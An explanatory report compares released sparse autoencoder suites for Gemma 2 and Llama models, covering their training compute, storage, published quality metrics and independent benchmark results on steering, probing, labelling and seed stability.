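Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind report in their paper that Gemma Scope took over 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In the announcement, they put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The second figure excludes the compute used to produce distillation labels, the predictions of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.

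The two can be compared using a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens:

GPT-3: 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³, of which 20% is 6.3 × 10²²

Gemma 2 9B: 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³, of which 15% is 6.5 × 10²²

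Both come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations. Applying the same rule to the full list of SAEs, with five sparsity levels for each, gives a similar total of 5.9 × 10²². An SAE with M latents for activations with n entries has about 2nM parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, n is 3,584, so a 131K SAE has about 940 million parameters, and training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

In this sum, the 131K SAEs for the 9B model account for almost half of the compute. The 1M SAEs cover only six combinations of model and layer but account for about 30%, because they are so wide and DeepMind trained each one on 16 billion tokens. The other widths in the feature-splitting suite took much less compute, so a group that wanted such a series for one layer of Llama would need far less than DeepMind used. By the same rule, EleutherAI's four 64x SAEs come to less than 5 × 10²⁰ operations, under a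 hundredth of the total for Gemma Scope.

Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131K SAE in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. The 9B model has 126 combinations of layer and site, so training a 131K SAE for each at five sparsity levels would take the eight chips about 630 days.

Unlike EleutherAI, DeepMind saved the activations to disk before training. The activations for 8 billion tokens at every layer and site of the 2B and 9B models took up about 17 pebibytes (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). The longer runs, the 27B model and some spare tokens brought the total to about 20 pebibytes.

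Storing activations made sense because DeepMind used the same ones many times. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, three times as many as training a 131K SAE on the resulting activations. Rerunning the model for every width and sparsity level would have taken more compute than training the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The disks also had to be fast, since training a single SAE for the 9B model requires more than a gibibyte of data per second. DeepMind therefore trained several SAEs with different values of λ from one shared data stream.

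They recommend generating activations during training for groups that lack the disk space or know their settings in advance. EleutherAI was close to that situation because it trained few SAEs per site. DeepMind could train Gemma Scope at many sparsity levels partly because it had the storage to reuse its activations.

### DeepMind's aim and its list of open problems

In DeepMind's announcement, Lieberum and colleagues say they hope to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". In the paper, they hope that training the SAEs once will spare other researchers the cost of doing so "again and again", and they expect the suite to remain useful for years even as training methods improve.

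Along with the weights, they published a list of 25 open problems, written by Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team. Several are about whether SAEs can be trusted, including whether they find the concepts a model really uses or invent combinations like the "red car" latent, how much they miss, and whether what they miss matters. Others are about whether SAEs are useful for practical tasks, such as steering or detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and Nanda insists on comparing them with fair baselines. A third group concerns language models themselves, including what fine-tuning changes inside a model, what happens during chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether learning from examples in a prompt is real learning. The rest cover circuit analysis and improvements to SAEs, such as storing them at lower numerical precision.

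Only one of the 25 problems, finding the algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition, names a Gemma model. The rest could be studied equally well on Llama with the right SAEs. DeepMind released most of the tools needed to study the problems along with the list itself. Matching latents between adjacent layers requires SAEs at every layer, which Llama Scope also provides. Studying feature splitting is much easier with SAEs of several widths. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs keep the heads separate, so they are well suited to testing whether attention features are spread across several heads. For studying fine-tuning, it helps to have SAEs for the base and tuned versions of a model at the same layers, and Gemma Scope has them at three layers.

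### Gemma Scope beside the Llama suites

The table lists the releases in chronological order. "Sparsity levels" means the number of separately trained SAEs for each combination of layer, site and width.

| Release | Date | Model | Layers | Sites | Widths | Sparsity levels | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI 32x | By 9 July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Layer by layer | Residual | 131K | 1 | No |
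| EleutherAI 32x v2 | 12 July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Odd layers 1–29, and 24 | Embeddings, residual | 131K | 1 | No |
| Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | Residual, attention, MLP; transcoders | 16K and 65K; up to 1M at selected layers | About 5 | No |
| Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K and 131K; up to 1M at selected layers | About 5 | Residual at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
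| Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 | Residual | 131K | Several | No |
| EleutherAI 32x | July or August 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 23, 29 | MLP | 131K | 1 | No |
| EleutherAI 64x | About September 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 23, 29 | Residual, MLP | 262K | 1, adjustable in use | No |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | Residual, attention, MLP; transcoders | 32K and 131K | 1 | No |
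| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19 | Residual | Not stated | 1 | Yes |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 50 | Residual | 65K | 1 | Yes |

EleutherAI had SAEs for Llama 3 8B online at least three weeks before Gemma Scope was released, so DeepMind was not the first to offer SAEs for a modern model of this size. DeepMind's lead was in SAEs for attention and MLP outputs, and it lasted until October 2024. If researchers still preferred Gemma 2 long after that, coverage of layers and sites could be the whole reason only if those who started with Gemma in the summer of 2024 stayed with it.

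Llama Scope is as complete as Gemma Scope for a project that needs one SAE at every layer and site of an 8B or 9B model. It is better for transcoders because it has two widths at every layer of an 8B model, while Gemma Scope has transcoders only for the 2B model. OpenMOSS also trained on a public dataset, so users can look up the kind of text the SAEs learned from. DeepMind trained on text similar to the first Gemma's pretraining data, which it has not released.

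Only Gemma Scope offers separately trained sparsity levels and a matched series of widths. EleutherAI's 64x SAEs come closest on sparsity because theirs is adjustable, but they cover two layers and use the same set of latents at every setting. For chat models, the choice is between Gemma Scope's SAEs, which cover three layers, and Goodfire's, which cover one layer per model. Goodfire's advantages are that its SAEs were trained on real conversations and that one of them is for a 70B model.

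Gemma Scope is also the only one of these suites that fully covers two model sizes, so a researcher can test whether a result from the 2B model holds in the 9B. The smaller model's size may matter more. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2 2B takes up about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B, so it fits on an ordinary consumer graphics card with room for several SAEs. None of the Llama suites in the table covers a model that small.

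## The quality figures each group published

OpenMOSS and DeepMind both published detailed evaluations of their suites. EleutherAI scored the labels for some of its latents, and Goodfire released little more than an L0 for each SAE. Lieberum and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on how to measure SAE quality reliably, so each group chose its own measures and mostly compared its SAEs with others for the same language model.

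### Accuracy at a given sparsity

OpenMOSS tested Llama Scope on 50 million tokens kept out of the training data. It compared the suite with SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty, which was a weak baseline by late 2024. Llama Scope was at least as accurate with about 50 active latents per token, compared with about 150 for the L1 SAEs, so someone examining a token has a third as many latents to read.

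DeepMind compared its JumpReLU SAEs with stronger baselines. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, all with 131K latents, at each of the three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31. Gated SAEs, an earlier DeepMind design, compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs had consistently lower delta loss than Gated SAEs. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs and often slightly better, which the paper calls "a mild improvement".

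If the same holds on Llama, the choice between TopK and JumpReLU should make little difference to the quality of the two suites. The evidence is limited. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report similar results from preliminary experiments on Pythia, a family of smaller models, but did not test Llama or OpenMOSS's modified version of TopK.

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues plotted delta loss against L0 on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens), drawn from the same kind of text as the training data. Each curve joins SAEs of one width trained at different sparsity levels, and a lower curve means a better trade-off. The group also released the results for each SAE.

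The curves for different widths show that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0, but their latents are active less often on average. With an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on about one token in 330 in a 16K SAE and about one in 10,500 in a 524K SAE. Anyone labelling the wider SAE therefore needs about 32 times as much text to collect the same number of examples per latent.

At every width, a small group of latents is active on a very large share of tokens. Goodfire had avoided TopK and JumpReLU because of such latents, and DeepMind's measurements partly support this concern. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents active on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated ones, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of an SAE, or 78 latents out of 131,072, and their number falls close to zero in the sparsest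 SAEs. But 78 latents that are each active on a tenth of all tokens would add about 8 to the L0, a noticeable part of the list of active latents that a researcher has to read.

L0 also counts a latent that barely affects the prediction the same as one that determines it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore weighted each active latent by its estimated effect on the model's score for the correct next token, and calculated the effective number of latents contributing to that score. The effect was spread across more latents in SAEs with a higher L0, especially on the residual stream, so raising L0 does more than add unimportant latents to the same few important ones.

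### Longer texts, other languages and lower precision

Both groups tested whether accuracy depends on a token's position in the text. OpenMOSS ran the more demanding test, using texts of 8,192 tokens after training on passages of 1,024. Reconstruction error was 12% higher by the end of these texts, which is a modest increase. For example, an error of 10% of the activation's squared length would rise to about 11%.

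Lieberum and colleagues measured error only within the first 1,024 tokens. It was close to zero on the first few tokens, then rose quickly. For attention SAEs, it was almost flat after about 100 tokens, while for residual stream SAEs it levelled off more slowly. For MLP SAEs, it peaked around the tenth token, then fell slightly. The group suggests that attention does more when there is more earlier text to use, while much of what MLPs do, such as recognising short phrases, needs little context. Testing an SAE only on very short prompts would therefore understate its error on longer text.

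Delta loss also varies with the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues measured it on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Gemma Scope did best on a set of mathematics exercises, perhaps because they are so formulaic. It did worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, probably because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. Gemma Scope is therefore least accurate for someone studying how Gemma 2 represents French or Finnish, and a missing latent would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

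Even the number of dead latents depends on the text and passage length used in the test. Paulo and colleagues ran a set of Gemma Scope SAEs with 131K latents each on 10 million tokens of RedPajama v2. With passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the figure fell to 5%. It was only 1% on 256-token passages from the Pile, which is closer to Gemma Scope's training data.

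Lieberum and colleagues trained all the SAEs with 32-bit numbers, then tested running both the SAEs and the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Delta loss hardly changed. Using bfloat16 reduces the size of a 131K SAE for Gemma 2 9B from about 3.8 gigabytes to 1.9, which helps researchers load SAEs for many layers at once.

### How readable the latents are

OpenMOSS had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 768 latents from Llama Scope for interpretability, and it rated about 10% of them uninterpretable. With a random sample of that size, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The choice of judge adds more uncertainty because another judge could be more or less strict, so the result can't be compared with a percentage from a different study.

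DeepMind used human judges as well as a model. In the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. They looked at examples from across the latent's activation range and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it mostly had a single meaning. The ratings for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were very similar.

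Each kind of SAE received 135 of the 405 ratings. At a "yes" rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for one kind and about 12 for the difference between two kinds. The study rules out a large gap in readability but could easily have missed a small one. Five ratings per SAE are also too few to identify good and bad SAEs within the suite.

In the automated test, Google's Gemini Flash wrote a label for each of 1,000 latents in 154 SAEs, then used the label to predict how active the latent would be on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones, but scores varied far more within each kind than between kinds. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the labels, so the test does not show how well the labels work on new text. An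 SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero, though much lower than the trained SAEs.

These studies cover only SAEs with 131K latents at three layers of the 9B model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how well such scores predict an SAE's usefulness for tasks such as steering or circuit analysis.

Of the four groups, only EleutherAI has scored Llama and Gemma latents by the same method. Paulo and colleagues applied their detection and fuzzing tests to EleutherAI's Llama 3.1 SAEs and to Gemma Scope SAEs. The table gives the median scores. Guessing would score about 0.5.

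| Latents | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262K | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output, 262K | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131K | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16K | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The Llama latents have the better labels, but the comparison favoured them in several ways. EleutherAI had trained its Llama SAEs on RedPajama v2, which was also the test text. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because switching to the Pile raised Gemma's detection score by just 0.02. The Llama SAEs also have twice as many latents as the 131K Gemma SAEs, which may account for about another 0.01. Going from 16K to 131K latents, which is three doublings, raised Gemma's scores by 0.03 and 0.04.

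Layer choice could also affect the scores. EleutherAI's Llama SAEs cover only layers 23 and 29, while Gemma Scope covers every layer, and Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in Gemma's earliest layers. The two sets of scores also overlap a great deal. In both the Llama residual-stream SAEs and the 131K Gemma SAEs, the 75th percentile is 0.86 for fuzzing and 0.85 for detection. The scores are not evidence that Gemma Scope's latents are easier to label than EleutherAI's, so ease of labeling is unlikely to be what drew researchers to Gemma.

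### From base to instruction-tuned models

Both full suites consist mainly of SAEs for base models, so researchers studying chat behaviour need to know how well these SAEs work on the tuned versions. OpenMOSS tested its wide SAE for layer 15 on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the tuned one. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls on average by about 15% in the base model and 9% in the tuned one.

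Delta loss is measured from each model's own starting loss, so a smaller rise on the tuned model does not show that an SAE trained on the base model describes the tuned model better. That would be surprising, since the SAE was not trained on the tuned model. In a hypothetical example, inserting the SAE raises the base model's loss on some text from 2.00 to 2.162 and the tuned model's from 2.20 to 2.290. The tuned model's loss rises less, but that model had less predictive accuracy to lose and still predicts the text worse.

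An SAE trained on the base model's activations may fail to reconstruct what tuning added, which would make the tuned model behave a little more like the base model. On text that the base model predicts better, this would offset some of the damage from the SAE's other errors.

Lieberum and colleagues found that the loss sometimes fell when they ran Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs on users' messages to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A perfect SAE would leave the loss unchanged, so a drop means the SAE altered the activations in a way that happened to help. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to write good replies but not to predict what users will type. Delta loss on a chat model is therefore an unreliable measure of an SAE's accuracy, particularly on text the model did not write.

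Gemma Scope's main test, which used the tuned model's own replies to 1,024 prompts from the data used to tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, avoided most of this problem. The base-model SAEs came close to those trained on the tuned model in delta loss, but less close in reconstruction error. OpenMOSS could not make this comparison because it had no SAEs for the tuned Llama. Its test shows that the base-model SAE still works after tuning, but not how much better an SAE trained on the tuned model would be.

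Even the Gemma comparison may understate the benefit of training on chat, because DeepMind's SAEs for the tuned model were not trained on real replies either.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried rescaling the tuned model's activations to the average size of the base model's. This lowered L0 but made the overall trade-off very slightly worse, so users can apply the base-model SAEs without rescaling.

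### Why the two suites' figures cannot be ranked

OpenMOSS and DeepMind both report how much of the activations their SAEs capture, but they calculate it differently. OpenMOSS divides the squared error by the total squared length of the activations. DeepMind divides it by their variation around the mean, and reports the part left unexplained:

Llama Scope: variance explained = 1 − error / total squared length

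Gemma Scope: variance unexplained = error / variation around the mean

The two denominators differ because activations at a given site are not centred on zero. Their total squared length is the squared length of their average vector plus the variation around it. An SAE can reproduce this average with its constant vector c, without using any latents. OpenMOSS's formula, unlike DeepMind's, counts this towards the SAE's score.

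Suppose the average activation contributes 80 units of squared length and variation around it contributes 20, for a total of 100. An SAE with a squared error of 10 captures 1 − 10/100 = 90% by OpenMOSS's formula, but only 1 − 10/20 = 50% by DeepMind's.

| Reconstruction | Error | OpenMOSS's formula | DeepMind's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average vector every time | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| The SAE in the example | 10 | 90% | 50% |
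| A much better SAE | 2 | 98% | 90% |

The SAE in the first row gives the same output for every token, so it has learned nothing about the text, yet it scores 80% by OpenMOSS's formula. A score of 90% could belong to a mediocre SAE under one formula and a very good one under the other. The gap between the two scores varies by site because it depends on how large the average activation is compared with the variation. Converting one score into the other therefore requires measuring the average activation at each site.

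Delta loss has the same definition in both evaluations, but the values are not comparable because the models and the evaluation text differ. Llama Scope has an L0 of about 50, while Gemma Scope's default SAEs are the ones with L0 closest to 100, so comparing the defaults would give Gemma Scope about twice as many active latents per token. The models also tokenize text differently, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for Llama 3. An average token therefore covers a different amount of text in each model, and loss per token is not quite the same unit.

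The figures available in late 2024 therefore showed that each suite worked reasonably well on its own model, but not which suite was better. DeepMind's figures were more extensive, with results for SAEs at many widths and sparsity levels.

### What EleutherAI and Goodfire left unmeasured

EleutherAI's descriptions of its four Llama sets contain no L0, delta loss or reconstruction error. The 64x description also does not show how accuracy changes when users vary the sparsity. The lack of figures is a bigger problem for the v2 set because sixteen of its seventeen SAEs came from an unfinished run. Without a measurement for each layer, users cannot tell which of these early snapshots are good enough to use.

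The label scores from Paulo and colleagues do not fill this gap. An SAE can have easily labelled latents and still miss much of what the model represents, because the tests examine only the latents the SAE learned. The paper also gives the width of the SAEs it scored as 262K in the results but 65K in an appendix. The 262K figure is probably right, since it matches the 64x set.

Goodfire did measure accuracy but did not publish the results for its downloadable SAEs. Its release announcement says that it evaluated them on "typical sparsity and fidelity metrics", but the only values it gives are the two L0s. In its earlier work on Llama 3 8B, Goodfire had defined fidelity as

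fidelity = (loss with the SAE − normal loss) / (loss with the SAE's output set to zero − normal loss)

Despite the name, a lower value is better. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does as much damage as deleting the activation scores 1. Because the score is divided by the damage from deletion, it is easier to compare across layers than plain delta loss, but it can make a poor SAE look good. If deleting the activation raised the loss by 10, an SAE that raised it by 0.5 would score 0.05, even though a rise of 0.5 cuts the average probability of the correct token by about 40%.

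Goodfire also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate steered replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. The steered behaviours included melancholy and pirate speech, and the prompts ranged from greetings to factual questions. Goodfire published no average ratings for either SAE. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, but they do not estimate that fraction.

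Goodfire ran an unusually strict test of the preview SAE's labels. It gave a language model one label and four passages, and asked which passage activated the labelled latent. The other three passages came from latents with very similar labels. This penalises vague labels, which can score well when the wrong answers are random passages. But Goodfire never released that SAE for download, so the results are only weak evidence about the two SAEs that researchers can use.

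## Independent tests on Gemma 2 and Llama

Other researchers have since used the released SAEs for tasks such as steering, text classification and removing knowledge from a model. Most of these studies used either Gemma 2 or Llama, and the few that used both changed the language model and the SAE suite at the same time. Some of the studies are not fully independent. Neel Nanda, whose team made Gemma Scope, co-wrote two of the main studies on Gemma 2, and the main study on Llama comes from EleutherAI.

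### SAEBench and its eight measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is designed to score SAEs on the properties their users care about, because accurate reconstruction from few latents does not guarantee that the latents are useful. For example, an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but those latents would explain nothing. Only the first of the benchmark's eight measures is a standard measure of reconstruction.

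| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to pick out the text that activates it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent stays silent where a more specific one has taken over its role |
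| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves the detection of other concepts intact |

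Absorption is a side effect of sparsity. If an SAE has one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S", both must activate whenever the word "short" appears. The SAE can activate one fewer latent by building the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. A researcher who relies on the "starts with S" latent then misses a seemingly arbitrary set of words.

The test for spurious correlations starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns gender along with profession. The researchers delete the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on all four combinations:

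score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If deletion raised accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reached 95%, the score would be (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.6. A high score requires the SAE to keep gender and profession in separate latents.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were often hard to tell apart, but a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, did best on five of the eight measures even though its reconstruction was slightly worse. It trains nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets have to reconstruct the input on their own. Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope uses this design, so the results give little reason to expect that the choice between JumpReLU and TopK made one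 suite much more useful than the other.

The group also ran the benchmark on Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16K to 1M, for the 2B and 9B models. In the group's own SAEs, extra width worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations for every design except Matryoshka. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants a single latent to cover a whole concept, even though they reconstruct best.

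These rankings depend heavily on details of training. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers explain on the benchmark's web page that the earlier SAEs probably looked good because so many of their latents were dead. Comparisons between suites on two different models are even harder to interpret, because the models differ as well as the training recipes.

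### Steering with Gemma Scope

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can bring a chosen concept into a model's replies. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model then rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three questions: whether it is fluent, whether it follows the instruction and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

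score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any question makes the whole score zero. For example, a model that writes at length about baseball but never writes the requested poem scores zero.

Steering with Gemma Scope latents did worse than simple baselines. Prompting the model to include a concept worked best by a wide margin. SAEs also scored below LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

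Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark made the SAEs look worse than they are. The benchmark took its latents and their automatic labels from Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen say it also used the same steering strength for every latent.

They found new labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They tried strengths from 100 to 575, chose one for each latent, and scored it on replies they had not used to choose it.

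On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, latents chosen this way scored close to LoRA and matched it for several Stack Exchange sites. Prompting still did better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as poor as in the original benchmark. The selection seems to matter as well as the labels, because the selected latents steered better than the random ones even when both used Neuronpedia labels.

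The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not run LoRA on the new concepts, which were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels. The test also kept only the best 50 pairs, so it shows how Gemma Scope performs on concepts it represents well, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and hopes the SAE has a latent for it.

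Earlier work by Paulo and colleagues helps explain why Neuronpedia's labels steer poorly. They tested labels for Gemma Scope latents at layer 32 by using them to predict which text activates a latent and, separately, what the model writes when someone raises the latent's activation. Latents that did well on one test tended to do slightly worse on the other. For example, one latent makes Gemma write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, so a label based on that text would be a bad guide for steering.

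Gemma Scope's low score on *AxBench* is therefore partly due to how people chose and labelled its latents. These steering experiments all used Gemma, so they cannot show whether the Llama SAEs that Goodfire built for steering would have done better.

### Why the training text matters

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs with the same JumpReLU design as Gemma Scope's at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, around 1% of the amount DeepMind used for a typical Gemma Scope SAE. At the same width and sparsity, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's, presumably on medical text. Like DeepMind, they measured variance around the mean.

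The likely reason is that an SAE has a fixed number of latents and lowers its error most by using them for common patterns. Infectious mononucleosis is too rare in general web text to justify a latent, but it comes up often enough in medical exam questions, and one of the medical SAEs has a latent for it. The Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

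A linear function of the activation could also predict a good part of Gemma Scope's errors on this text, which suggests that the errors contain directions an SAE could have learned. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and less linearly predictable. The evidence on readability is weaker, because the comparison was between medical SAEs with 65K latents and Gemma Scope SAEs with 32K.

Gemma Scope can still be a good general-purpose suite, since the medical SAEs would probably do poorly on a novel or a computer program. But the choice of text had a much larger effect than DeepMind's switch from TopK to JumpReLU. Llama Scope was trained on SlimPajama and Gemma Scope on an unreleased mix, so a test on SlimPajama would favour Llama Scope. A fair comparison requires either test text that is equally unfamiliar to both or SAEs retrained on the same text.

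O'Neill and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that SAEs trained on chat had latents for refusing requests that SAEs trained on pretraining text missed. This supports Goodfire's decision to train on conversations.

### How many latents recur on Llama

The largest outside experiment on Llama tested how much an SAE depends on the random weights it starts with, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with the same design on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

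Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, and matched the SAEs once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

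When two SAEs with 131K latents were trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, only 30% of the latents in one (about 39,000) had a counterpart in the other. For two 32K SAEs on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

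In the experiments on smaller models, SAEs overlapped less when they were wider or had a higher K, and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. If Goodfire trained its released SAEs with the older L1 method, they may therefore be more stable than those from Llama Scope and EleutherAI, which use TopK.

Latents without a counterpart in the other SAE had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87.

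Later experiments across several models and SAE designs make this result less worrying. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of an SAE's performance at reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and often respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, however, they tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions from one seed to the next. Two SAEs may therefore cover the same region of the model's activity but divide it up differently.

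Paulo and Belrose did not test JumpReLU SAEs, so the 30% figure cannot be compared with one for Gemma Scope. They learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. This affects work that matches latents between neighbouring layers, which was one of DeepMind's suggested projects. Two SAEs may end up with similar latents in similar positions partly because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this contributed to the good results of an earlier study that matched Gemma Scope latents across layers. Measuring the effect of the seed on Gemma would require users to train their own SAEs.

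### Probing with both suites

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B to test whether SAEs help build better probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included spotting front-page headlines, judging grammar and deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player.

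For each task, the researchers encoded the model's activation at the last token with an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the model's activation directly.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, then compared the results. The procedure imitated someone who picks a method before seeing the test data. Testing many SAEs and reporting the best one would have favoured the SAEs by luck.

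On Gemma 2, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues report that their core results also hold on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

They also examined why earlier work found an advantage for SAEs. When each probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. Using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets. When the baselines also used the whole text, the figure dropped to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more information than the baselines.

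This design is better suited to comparing suites than most, because it measures each SAE against other methods applied to the same activations. If Gemma 2 represented the concepts more clearly than Llama, the baselines would benefit too. But the SAEs showed no gain over the baselines on either model, so there is no difference between the suites to measure. Researchers therefore had little reason to use either suite for probing, and no reason to prefer Gemma Scope's latents to Llama Scope's.

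Gemma Scope's range of SAEs was still useful in the study because it let Kantamneni and colleagues compare many widths and sparsity levels before the main experiments. They found that width hardly mattered and that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes. They could not have compared sparsity levels with Llama Scope, which has only one.

Paulo and colleagues also tested labels for both families, and EleutherAI's Llama latents scored somewhat higher than Gemma Scope's. However, these scores correlate only moderately with human ratings. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, so a reader may not notice the difference between the two suites' labels.

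*FADE* (2025) also evaluated labels, for Gemma Scope latents and for individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is even harder to use for comparing suites because it did not test a Llama SAE.

### Labels across languages and scripts

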